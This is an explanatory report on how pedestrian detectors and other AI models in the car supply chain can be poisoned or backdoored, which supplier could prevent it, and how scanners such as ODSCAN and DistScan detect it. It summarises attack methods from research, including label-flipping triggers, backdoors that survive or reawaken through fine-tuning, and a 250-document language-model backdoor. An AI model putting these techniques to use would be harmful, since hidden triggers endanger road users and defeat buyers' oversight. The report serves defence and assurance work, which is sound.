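The standard's definitions could cover data and model poisoning. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a customer as a person or organisation that receives a service or product, so a tier-one supplier that buys labelling is a customer. It defines an asset as anything that has value or contributes to value. A team could therefore treat the detector's weights or the training set as an asset, its integrity as the property to protect, and a hostile annotator as the threat.

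The standard's scope is less helpful for training data. A CIA divides up activities for an "item or component", and a component is a part that is logically and technically separable. A file of weights installed in a camera unit could meet that definition, but a dataset that stays on the supplier's servers probably doesn't. Annotators also work on systems outside the vehicle. The standard excludes such systems, including back-end servers, from its scope, though engineers can take them into account.

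Companies can still agree on a CIA that covers more. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, describes the agreements in Motional's development process as covering toolchains as well as carmakers and suppliers, with measurable obligations for each. A tier-one could use such an agreement to set rules for the software that stores its labels and trains its network.

Sii Poland's advice, published in August 2026, includes a short passage on engineers who use AI to model threats or look for vulnerabilities. It recommends recording any such use in the CIA, along with who is accountable for the result. It does not discuss components that are themselves trained on data.

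### Do tier-two suppliers need their own TARA?

According to Sii Poland, carmakers usually do the TARA at vehicle or system level and pass the resulting requirements down. Tier-two suppliers typically don't need to do their own and should concentrate on building the required protections into their hardware and software. Sii Poland says the standard also allows analyses at lower levels, and sometimes requires them where interfaces or responsibilities are unclear.

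This advice makes sense for a chip supplier working to a clear specification, but less sense for a data vendor or annotation contractor, which may be the only company that knows who can alter the files. In the invented example, a tier-one that follows the advice would have to assess the risk at the subcontractor's office without knowing that the office exists.

The tier-one could solve this problem by doing the full TARA itself and asking the contractor for the facts it needs, such as who has access to the labels and which companies do the work. Sii Poland also recommends asking tier-two suppliers for evidence early, before the parts are integrated. For training data, that would mean asking before the network is trained on the labels.

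### Off-the-shelf and out-of-context components

A tier-one that downloads a pretrained network may have nobody to make an agreement with. According to Packt's handbook chapter *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, a buyer can choose an off-the-shelf part, made without the buyer's product in mind, or have a third party develop or adapt one. In both cases the buyer takes on the component's security risks and wants to show that the finished product still complies with ISO/SAE 21434.

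A model provider that only publishes a network for download leaves all of the security work to the tier-one supplier.

Requirement RQ-06-22 of the standard calls for further activities when an off-the-shelf part has insufficient documentation, according to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), a paper on tracking software vulnerabilities in vehicles. The paper suggests binary analysis, the examination of compiled software, to find parts that are missing from the bill of materials. This could reveal an unlisted software library but not poisoned images, because a network's weights contain no list of the images used in training.

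The rule could still be useful to a carmaker. If a tier-one supplier cannot say anything about a network's training data, its documentation is arguably insufficient, and the carmaker can ask what further work the supplier did as a result. That work might include searching for backdoors or switching to a provider that discloses more.

The maker of an out-of-context component does some of the security work in advance. ISO/SAE's example is a processing unit that has assumed security requirements and can go into different systems. A specialist that sells one pedestrian detector to many carmakers could work the same way. As under ISO 26262, the maker's assumptions must hold in the buyer's vehicle. One assumption might be that whoever fine-tunes the detector will use trustworthy data. A buyer who accepts the component on those terms would also take on the job of checking the data.

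### Assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility

ISO and SAE are preparing a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, with two new ways for a customer to tell a supplier how much security it expects. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) indicates how rigorously the supplier should work. A targeted attack feasibility (TAF) indicates how feasible an attack may still be after the supplier has added its protections.

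An annex to the 2021 standard already introduces assurance levels. The draft reduces them to three (basic, intermediate and advanced), according to *Overview of PAS 8475*, a presentation by the project group's co-chair (Lightman, 2025). *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) explains how the levels pass down the supply chain. Engineers give each cybersecurity goal a level based on the impact of an attack and the route it would take. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its level, and the supplier develops each component to the highest level among its requirements. A higher level means broader or deeper work, but every requirement of the standard applies at all levels.

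For example, the level could determine who assesses the supplier's work. Wooderson sets out a proposal that requires no assessment at the lowest level. At the middle level, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. At the highest level, the assessor would also have to be independent of those people's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. A carmaker that lets its tier-one assess itself would at least know how independent the assessor was of the development team.

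Wooderson acknowledges that a single definition of the levels is hard to apply to every tier, and suggests a separate profile for each. The suggested profiles cover vehicle systems, control units, software, hardware and chip designs, but not data or labelling. A tier-one could ask an annotation contractor to work at the advanced level, but the two companies would have to decide for themselves what that meant. It might mean that two people label each image independently.

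Targeted attack feasibility lets a customer specify the result it wants without sharing its system's architecture. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component from a supplier for a system in which a secure gateway protects that component. The customer tells the supplier that attacks along the component's communication path should have at most medium feasibility once protections are in place. The supplier can choose the protections.

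A carmaker could set a target for the feasibility of altering training labels without knowing which company annotates the images. The tier-one would then have to work out how easily an annotator could add 200 poisoned images, and what would make it harder. But a supplier that sees only the target may not know what its component does in the vehicle. An annotation contractor that doesn't know its labels affect emergency braking has less reason to take tampering seriously.

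In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (December 2025) expected the targets to appear in a purely informative annex, which would also give them less weight than the rest of the document. A customer that wants a target to bind its supplier should write it into the CIA.

PAS 8475 is running late. Krzeszewski (2024), a co-convener of the working group, planned publication for July 2025. By December 2025, Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026. The German standards body DIN lists a draft dated July 2026 in its catalogue (*Road vehicles*, 2026). BSI lists a companion report on verification and validation, ISO/SAE TR 8477, as already published. It too contains only guidance, on a subject that Wooderson says the 2021 standard treats at a very high level.

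### The second edition

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still current. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), Krzeszewski expected development of the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. Omnex expects publication in the second quarter of 2029. Companies negotiating agreements now will therefore be working with the first edition for some time.

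Several of the planned changes concern suppliers. The working group intends to add guidance on out-of-context work by companies with only partial information, and on carrying out a TARA from a supplier's point of view. It also plans to introduce the idea of a "generic component". This guidance could help a tier-one supplier that knows its training data well but not every vehicle its detector will go into.

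Krzeszewski does not list training data among the main themes. The group has decided to keep the standard's scope and structure, so it will still exclude systems outside the vehicle and refer to other standards that apply to them. The second edition is therefore likely to exclude labelling platforms and training servers.

Separate SAE task forces are working on how companies exchange TARA information and on bills of materials for the supply chain. Krzeszewski says the second edition may include some of their results. A common format for bills of materials would give suppliers an obvious place to record a model's origin, if the task force decides to include models and data.

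## Where can poison enter, and which supplier could stop it there?

A threat analysis can cover poisoning only if its writers know where in the supply chain an attacker could work. ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from the European telecoms standards institute, describes three ways to tamper with training data: adding malicious samples, altering existing ones, and altering labels. Which company can best stop an attack depends on whether the attacker changes the images, the labels or a trained model.

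In 2021 ETSI found no law, policy or standard written specifically for the security of data supply chains. Several documents now cover at least part of the subject, but they assign the work to different parties.

### Collecting and licensing images

The images can already be poisoned when the tier-one supplier buys them. Someone at the data vendor could alter recordings, or an outsider could alter pictures that a company later downloads from the web.

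*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap the second route can be. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users receive from it. The researchers calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two well-known collections with hundreds of millions of entries.

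A carmaker's suppliers record most of their road footage themselves, so web poisoning is mainly a risk for the pretrained network, whose provider may have trained it on pictures downloaded from a published list of web addresses. The list's publisher can reduce the risk by including a hash of each picture. The model provider can then reject any picture that no longer matches its hash, though it will also lose pictures that a website has harmlessly resized.

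Altered recordings can also pass through honest labelling. *Mirage* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers added false points to cars in a small fraction of the training recordings and left every label correct. They wanted the trained detector to report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car whenever the same points appeared on that person. An annotator checking the boxes would have nothing to correct, so the data vendor or whoever stored the recordings is the party that could have prevented this attack.

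Poison can also enter the training data of driving models that combine images with language. These models learn from images paired with text, so a hostile annotator can alter more than a box and a class. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti in the scene together with a change of language in the text as the trigger. With 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack worked 90 per cent of the time on average against one such model, and the backdoor never activated without the trigger.

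### Labelling

An annotator can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, assumed an attacker with only this access, as might happen when a company outsources annotation but audits the images. Their trigger was an ordinary sight, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers found 1,779 suitable images among the 118,287 in a public training set (1.5 per cent) and changed the labels so that the detector would either miss the person or classify them as a stop sign.

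They then filmed people with umbrellas in nine videos, varying the light, distance and camera angle. The attack succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time when the person and umbrella kept a steady position, and more than 95 per cent when they moved naturally. It also got past three published defences.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that physical triggers can work on a driving task. It used traffic cones as the trigger and tested the attack on public datasets and real vehicles. The poisoned network misplaced the lane, which could send a car off the road or into oncoming traffic. One version of the attack used false lane labels, but the other used labels that looked correct, so even a careful annotation contractor would probably have passed the images.

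For attacks that do rely on false labels, the annotation contractor and its subcontractor control the labelling, and limiting which images each annotator can open may help a great deal. Suppose the contractor in the umbrella experiment had assigned the images at random and let each annotator see only their own share. An annotator who labelled 1 per cent of the collection would have seen about 18 of the 1,779 useful images. Zhao and colleagues report that their attack needs more than 0.9 per cent of the whole collection, or about 1,065 images, so an annotator acting alone would have had to label roughly 60 per cent of the collection.

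The limit does not restrain a supervisor who can edit everyone's labels or whoever writes the labelling instructions. It also helps little if the subcontractor itself is hostile and labels the entire dataset.

### How many bad images does an attacker need?

The invented example has only 200 poisoned images in a million, a far smaller share than in the camera experiments above. At the 0.9 per cent minimum for the umbrella attack, an attacker would need more than 9,000 images, about 45 times as many.

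The best evidence that a small number of poisoned samples can compromise a model comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

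It is not safe to assume that camera detectors work the same way. If they did, an attacker could poison a huge dataset about as easily as a small one, and buying more clean images would be no protection. A detector trains on labelled boxes and usually goes through the same images many times, while a language model may train on most of its text only once. Repetition could make each poisoned image more effective, but other differences could have the opposite effect. The type of trigger probably matters too. A fixed printed pattern looks much the same in every image, so a network may learn it from fewer examples than it needs for people and umbrellas in many positions.

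An attacker using a printed pattern might therefore need only two hundred images, but the driving experiments don't establish that number. A tier-one supplier deciding how strictly to guard its labels should not rely on the attacker needing thousands of images or treat 250 as a known threshold for a camera.

### The pretrained network

A model provider, or anyone who can replace the provider's files, could put a backdoor into a network before the tier-one downloads it. The tier-one then fine-tunes the network on its own road scenes, but this may not remove the backdoor, even if the scenes are clean.

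A backdoor can survive retraining. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a detector for US traffic signs, then retrained part of the network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network still lost about 25 per cent of its accuracy on average when the backdoor's trigger was present.

Newer attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers hid a backdoor in parts of the model that change little during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still worked 95.3 and 91.7 per cent of the time in two sets of simulated tasks, and 79.8 per cent of the time on real robots. An older attack worked about 32 to 39 per cent of the time in the same tests. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95.0 per cent of its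 tasks, against 96.4 per cent for a normal one, so a buyer would have little reason to investigate.

Persistence varies with the attack. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a study of language models, fine-tuned a backdoored model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The attack's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. The model sorted the articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had a backdoor. The language model and the robots differ from car cameras, but a pedestrian detector built on a downloaded vision network is also pretrained and then fine-tuned.

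A backdoor can lie dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) demonstrates this for vision encoders, the general networks that turn an image into a form other software can use. The attacker, who needs no access to the buyer's data, suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder, and the buyer's fine-tuning brings it back. An earlier attack of this type relied on the buyer leaving some layers unchanged, but this one still works when the buyer retrains the whole network. A tier-one supplier could therefore test the encoder carefully on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning.

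The Australian Signals Directorate lists fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network) and compression among the techniques that can disrupt malicious changes to a model. It says only that they can reduce some attacks, which is consistent with the fall to 40 per cent. Given these findings, though, a tier-one should not count fine-tuning it already planned to do as a security measure.

Only the model provider can prevent poisoning during the original training. The tier-one can reduce the risk mainly through its choice of provider. It can prefer a provider that documents its data, or pay more for a network from a specialist that will accept security duties.

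### Outsourced training

Some companies hire another firm to train their models. The main experiment in *BadNets* simulated this arrangement with a malicious trainer who returned a network that did well on the customer's own test images. The network classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, but it was about as accurate on ordinary signs as an honestly trained network. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

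A hired trainer has more power than an annotator or a data vendor because it controls the data, the labels and the training process. Even an honest trainer may have a dishonest employee. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes an insider who alters a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained network) and forces the training run to restart from it. Poison can also enter through the training code and the many software libraries it depends on.

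The company running the training can prevent much of this by having a second person review every code change, and by signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature before using it. A tier-one supplier that does its own training on rented computers keeps most of these controls. If it outsources the training entirely, it has to trust the contractor to apply them.

### Integration

Before the tier-one installs the trained network, engineers convert it into a format that the camera's processor can run. Both the tier-one and the carmaker may later send out updates. Anyone who can replace the file during these steps can swap in a backdoored network without poisoning any data.

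Some model file formats can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file, and CoSAI warns that conversion systems are exposed to this risk. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which people kept uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. An attacker who gets into an engineer's computer through such a file could then change the pedestrian detector's training data or weights.

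The tier-one controls most of this link because it converts the network and builds the camera unit. It can refuse unsafe formats and sign the finished file, and the camera can check the signature before loading the file. The carmaker can require the same check for updates. This is one of the few places where the carmaker can prevent an attack directly, although a network poisoned before signing would still pass the check.

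### Which controls keep poison out?

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that preventing data poisoning often works better than detecting it. Most guidance recommends some combination of four preventive controls, but none of them stops all poisoning.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Use of data from unknown sources | Altered images from a trusted source | Data provider and model provider (CoSAI); developer (ETSI) |
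| Hashes and signatures | Changes during storage or transfer | Changes made before the owner computed the hash | Developer, for model parts (ETSI); model provider (CoSAI) |
| Vetting and access limits for annotators | One annotator changing many labels | A hostile supervisor or subcontractor | Organiser of the annotation (China) |
| Isolated training environments | Outsiders and unrelated staff altering a training run | Poison already in the data | Developer (ETSI) |

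A provenance record states where data came from and what has happened to it since. CoSAI's supply-chain paper ranks such records among the most effective defences against poisoning and calls for them to include exact versions, points of origin, hashes, and every step of cleaning or conversion. The Australian agency cautions that robust methods for tracking every change to a dataset are still being developed.

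ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a full European Standard, says that developers who use public training data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of download. According to ETSI, people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Developers can then use the record to check whether a reported attack affected their own dataset, so it helps them respond to poisoning more than prevent it.

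Hashes and signatures protect files that were sound to begin with. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they pass on, which would let the tier-one confirm that it has the same pretrained network the provider released. There is no equivalent rule for images or labels, although companies that control data must be able to authenticate their assets and track versions.

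China has the most detailed rules for annotators. Its draft *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) places most duties on the person or organisation that runs the annotation. That organiser must limit annotators to the data for their assigned tasks, record every access and change, and withdraw access from anyone who loses their qualification over a security risk. Nobody may hold more than one of the roles of annotator, reviewer, arbitrator and supervisor in the same task. An annotator therefore cannot approve their own false label, though two people working together could still get one approved.

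The draft's vetting is mostly about competence. Organisers choose people with the abilities a role requires, and annotators have to pass an assessment after security training. This would help with honest mistakes and some careless handling of data, but it would do less against a skilled annotator who took a bribe.

To protect the training run, ETSI tells developers to develop and tune models in dedicated environments, with technical barriers around them and only the access each person needs. Training data that isn't based on public sources may be present only in those environments. Under a strict reading, a tier-one that sends private road footage to a labelling office would have to treat the office as part of its development environment and protect it accordingly. Few labelling contracts probably account for this.

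### Where the guidance disagrees

CoSAI has also published the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which deals specifically with who does what. Its central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. This is meant to stop companies from blaming each other after an incident while the repair stalls.

The framework defines eight roles. A data provider checks the quality of its data and tracks where it came from. A model provider documents its model, publishes vulnerabilities and traces the data from its raw form to the finished model. Both therefore have provenance duties, which seems to break the rule unless each is accountable for its own part of the chain. The matrices that assign tasks leave out the data provider. The framework also has no separate role for annotators, so a labelling company would have to count as a data provider, even though the definition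 refers to companies that supply datasets.

The model provider role also fits more than one company in the invented example. CoSAI counts anyone who substantially modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers those who distribute fine-tuned models. A tier-one that adapts a downloaded network and sells it in a camera is a model provider under both definitions, and so is the company it downloaded the network from. If a backdoor turns up, each can blame the other unless they have agreed where one company's work ended and the other's began.

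ETSI often gives the same duty to developers, system operators and data custodians, and does not require a single accountable party. A data custodian is anyone who controls permissions for data and its integrity, and there may be several. In the invented example, the data vendor, the annotation contractor, the subcontractor and the tier-one could all be data custodians.

ETSI also ties the duty to check and clean data to the access each party has. This is fair to a company that never sees the labels, but it gives a tier-one an incentive to see less so that it has less to check. Another rule partly offsets this by requiring due diligence on outside providers. The Australian agency, by contrast, tells the organisation that builds or buys the system to gain full visibility of its supply chain, including subcontractors. A tier-one following that advice would have to find out who actually labelled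 the data.

European lawmakers concentrate responsibility further. CEN/CLC/JTC 21's draft standard *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) supports the EU's AI Act and takes its roles from that law. The main role is the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. Data vendors and annotators have no role of their own. The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

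Having one named company helps a regulator, but it helps less with prevention, because the provider may be several contracts away from the person editing the labels. The draft also describes its aim as resilience against "unauthorized third parties". A hostile annotator does not clearly fit that description, because the contractor has authorised them to edit labels, but the draft's definition of a data poisoning attack is broad enough to include them.

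The draft may not bind car suppliers, because it applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate type-approval law. Companies that the draft doesn't bind can still choose to use it. The European standards bodies opened the draft for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard in January 2027.

China's annotation standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025, but it is recommended rather than compulsory and applies only to generative AI. The final version is organised differently from the draft and has no separate headings for access control or data transmission, so the exact access rules may have changed. A related standard on generative AI services, translated by CSET, a research centre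 at Georgetown University, refers to it for annotation. That standard is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, which has little to do with drawing boxes around pedestrians.

| Guidance | Who guards the labels? | Who guards the pretrained network? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Data provider, if that includes annotators | Model provider | Voluntary |
| Australian Signals Directorate | The organisation building or buying the system | The same organisation | Advice |
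| ETSI | Data custodians and developers | The developer that releases it, with checks by those who reuse it | Voluntary standard |
| CEN/CLC/JTC 21 | Provider of the whole AI system | Provider of the whole AI system | Draft |
| China's annotation standard | Organiser of the annotation | Outside its scope | Recommended, generative AI only |

CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a compliance guide from a Chinese industry association, would fit car suppliers better because it is broader, covering annotation for AI in general, from collecting the data to deleting it. It is meant for labelling companies in China and for the customers who inspect and accept their work. A tier-one supplier elsewhere could still borrow the Chinese approach by asking its annotation contractor for access granted task by task, change logs and separate reviewers, and by requiring the contractor to ask the same of any subcontractor.

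## Which party could detect a backdoor before the vehicle is sold?

Preventive controls can fail, so someone also has to check for poisoning that they miss. A company can only test what it has access to. The tier-one supplier usually has the images, labels and neural network, while the carmaker may have only a sealed camera unit.

| What a tester needs | Who normally has it | What the tester can do with it |
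|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Data vendor, then the tier-one; annotators while they label | Sample inspection for altered pictures |
| Labels and their images | Annotation contractor and subcontractor, then the tier-one | Sample inspection for false labels |
| Training records (data versions, settings, saved copies) | Tier-one; model provider for the original training | Tracing which data went into the network; statistical filtering, given the data and weights too |
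| Weights | Tier-one; model provider for the pretrained network | Weight scanning, trigger reconstruction |
| Finished camera unit | Tier-one, then the carmaker | Black-box testing |

In sample inspection, people look through a random share of the images. Statistical filtering uses software to find training examples that stand out from others with the same label. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists six methods that search the training data for poison, all of which need the full dataset and access to the trained network's internals. Weight scanning looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the network on any images. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the network to find a pattern that would make it fail. A black-box tester can only feed in images and look at the outputs.

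The tier-one can use all of these methods on its own detector, so it is best placed to find a backdoor, but it usually lacks the model provider's original training images. It also has reasons not to search thoroughly, since finding a backdoor could delay a delivery, and one of its own employees could have planted it. A carmaker that leaves all detection to the tier-one has no protection against such an insider.

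### How many images would someone have to inspect?

Suppose the tier-one inspects a random share f of a dataset that contains k poisoned images. A reviewer who sees a poisoned image recognises it with probability r. The inspection therefore catches any given poisoned image with probability f·r and misses it with probability 1 − f·r. The chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f·r)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is about

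1 − (1 − f·r)^k

The invented example has 200 poisoned images in a million.

| Images inspected | Chance of a find if r = 1 | Chance of a find if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 87% | 10% |
| 100,000 (10%) | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300,000 (30%) | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspecting 1 per cent of the images works well if reviewers recognise every poisoned image they see, but badly if they recognise only one in twenty. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned image, they would need to inspect about 15,000 images in the first case and about 300,000 in the second.

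Experiments suggest that r can be very low. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) asked 20 people to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They chose wrongly nearly 80 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce, even though they had been told what triggers typically look like. People did somewhat better in *WaNet* (2021), where 40 trained participants judged German traffic signs one at a time. They mistook 38.6 per cent of the poisoned signs for genuine ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

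The researchers had designed both triggers to be hard to spot. A printed pattern next to a pedestrian is visible, but streets are full of posters and stickers, so a reviewer has to suspect that this one matters. False alarms also matter. Someone who tossed a coin for each image would flag half of the poisoned ones, but in a sample of 10,000 that probably contains two poisoned images, they would catch one and also flag about 5,000 clean images.

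The formula also assumes that reviewers miss each image independently. If their instructions don't cover printed patterns, they may miss all 200 for the same reason, and inspecting more images would hardly help.

### Why can a poisoned batch pass a label-quality test?

An attacker might poison the 200 images by deleting the box around the pedestrian next to the pattern. A reviewer could easily notice the missing box, but would have difficulty telling whether it was an attack or a mistake, because honest annotators forget boxes too.

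Suppose the tier-one accepts a batch if no more than 1 per cent of the images have a label error, and honest annotators make errors in 0.5 per cent. The million images then contain 5,000 with honest errors and 200 with poisoned labels, or 0.52 per cent in total. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 52 errors, of which two would be poisoned. The batch would pass comfortably, and the reviewer would record the two poisoned labels as boxes the annotator forgot to draw.

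Real datasets can be much worse than this. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) re-examined KITTI, a public driving dataset, and found that at least 18 per cent of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Software for finding such errors left up to 66 per cent of them undetected. Such software often compares the labels with a detector's predictions. If the tier-one trained that detector on the same poisoned data, the detector may well miss the same objects that the labels omit, so the software would not flag them.

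The companies also need to agree on what an error is. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts KITTI's label errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. A badly drawn box can count as misaligned or missing, depending heavily on how much overlap with the correct box the researchers require. Under a contract that is strict about missing pedestrians but lenient about misaligned boxes, the same batch could therefore pass or fail depending on that threshold. Heyn and colleagues found that the car industry focused too much on the precision and quantity of labels and too little on their consistency.

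Some poisoned batches, such as those in the *Mirage* attack, contain no label errors and could get a perfect score. CoSAI warns that standard quality assessments may miss advanced poisoning.

To test for poisoning, the tier-one supplier would have to collect label errors from the whole dataset and check whether an unusual number involve the same object, annotator or delivery. Two missing bounding boxes in a sample are too few to show a pattern.

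### How well do scanners find backdoored networks?

A tester who has the network can search it directly, without the images. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop scanners for this. The programme focused on finished networks because buyers often cannot see the training data. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its testers built 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors.

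Weight scanning is fast and needs little computing power. It worked best on small networks when the tester had a reference set of networks known to be clean or backdoored, and it was much less effective on large networks. Trigger reconstruction needs more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

Researchers usually score a scanner by its AUC. A score of 1 means the scanner rates every backdoored network as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In TrojAI's two rounds on object detectors, the type of network that finds pedestrians, trigger reconstruction scored 0.96 and 0.93.

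ODSCAN, the scanner behind these results, starts with a few clean images and estimates which class an attacker might want to turn into which other class. It places a patch near an object and adjusts it repeatedly to make the detector misclassify the object. If it finds a patch that works reliably enough, it reports a backdoor. Older scanners needed 50 hours on average to check one detector, while ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It classified 94 per cent of 594 detectors correctly.

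ODSCAN did far worse on a different set of backdoors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 288 detectors in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), using triggers that affect every object in the scene at once. ODSCAN classified all the detectors as clean, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy in each comparison. It searches for a single-colour patch that turns one class into another, and these triggers did not fit that description. An attacker who knows which scanner a carmaker uses could choose a trigger that the scanner doesn't search for.

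Wang and colleagues' scanner, DistScan, makes no assumption about the trigger. An object detector first produces many overlapping guesses, and a filter then removes the duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the unfiltered guesses. In an unpoisoned detector, these frequencies should roughly match those in the training data. Poisoning tends to shift them, even when no trigger is present.

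| Scanner | What the tester needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Weights, a few clean images | 594 object detectors from TrojAI | 94% correct |
| ODSCAN | The same | 288 object detectors with scene-wide triggers | 50% correct |
| DistScan | Unfiltered guesses, clean images, number of training objects in each class | The same 288 | 97% correct |
| DistScan | The same | 360 more, with other attacks and designs | AUC 0.87 |
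| DeBackdoor | Ability to run the network and read its scores, a few clean images | 2,000 image classifiers | AUC 1.0, or 0.9 in one setting |

Across the 288 detectors, DistScan missed 12 of the 216 with backdoors and raised one false alarm. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each scanner the best accuracy on the detectors under test. A tier-one supplier judging a single detector has to choose the cut-off in advance. The backdoor in the invented example hides only the pedestrian beside the pattern, so the score of 0.87 on a wider range of attacks is probably a better guide for that case.

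DeBackdoor is the closest to what a carmaker could do alone. Popovic and colleagues assumed that a buyer can run the model but not inspect it, and has a few clean images. Their method starts with a random trigger and makes small changes, usually keeping those that fool the model more often. It reports a backdoor if it finds a trigger that works on more than 95 per cent of images. The tester has to specify the general type of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter, but not its details.

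The test networks were classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image, and many of the images were tiny. The lower score of 0.9 came from handwritten digits, where a large patch could redraw the digit and fool even a clean network. A car camera produces large images containing many objects. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks and higher-resolution images, and that triggers covering the whole image are harder still. The carmaker would also need a way to feed digital images into the camera unit and read its confidence scores, which a production unit may not provide.

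### What can go wrong with a scan?

Scanners can become too specialised to the networks they were trained on. Reese and colleagues describe one team whose early entries did very well on their training networks and poorly on unseen ones. Scanners built for one TrojAI round often did badly on networks from another. NIST, which hosts the results, warns that a score applies only to the dataset in that test, not to the scanner's performance in general. A tier-one that reports "94 per cent accuracy" to a carmaker should therefore say which networks and triggers the figure comes from.

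Backdoors that work only some of the time can also be harder to find. In one TrojAI experiment on language models, four scanners with perfect scores on reliable backdoors got mixed results on less reliable ones, and the worst scanner did little better than guessing. In another experiment, the scores fell only slightly. An unreliable backdoor could still be dangerous in a car, because a poster showing the trigger at a busy crossing would get many chances to work.

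False alarms are a problem too, because training without any tampering can produce something very like a backdoor, which TrojAI's researchers call a "natural" trojan. For example, a network might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut without having planted it. A carmaker would want the tier-one to fix such a flaw in a pedestrian detector anyway, but finding it does not show that anyone poisoned the data.

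When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms may be false. Suppose one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches it but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. A buyer who scanned all 1,000 would get about 51 alarms, only one of them real. Engineers therefore need a way to investigate alarms before accusing a supplier.

Trigger reconstruction helps because it produces a picture that both companies can examine, but the pictures can be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at reconstructed triggers and chose from eight descriptions. In one team's entries, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 5 per cent recognised wood grain.

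Fine-tuning can reactivate a dormant backdoor, so the tier-one should scan the network again after its last round of training. A clean test does not prove that the network has no backdoor.

### Can a customer test without seeing trade secrets?

Suppliers most want to protect the material that is most useful for testing, namely the model's parameters and training data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, says that parameters are typically critical intellectual property and that training data may contain company secrets or personal data. A carmaker with a copy of the parameters could have another supplier build on them. The tier-one may also sell the same detector to that carmaker's competitors.

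Some tests require the supplier to disclose much less than others. For DistScan, the tier-one could give the carmaker counts of the pedestrians, cars and signs in its training data, and a test version of the camera that outputs the detector's unfiltered predictions. The carmaker would not see the training images or model weights. But it would have to trust the counts, and a dishonest supplier could adjust them to make a backdoored detector look normal.

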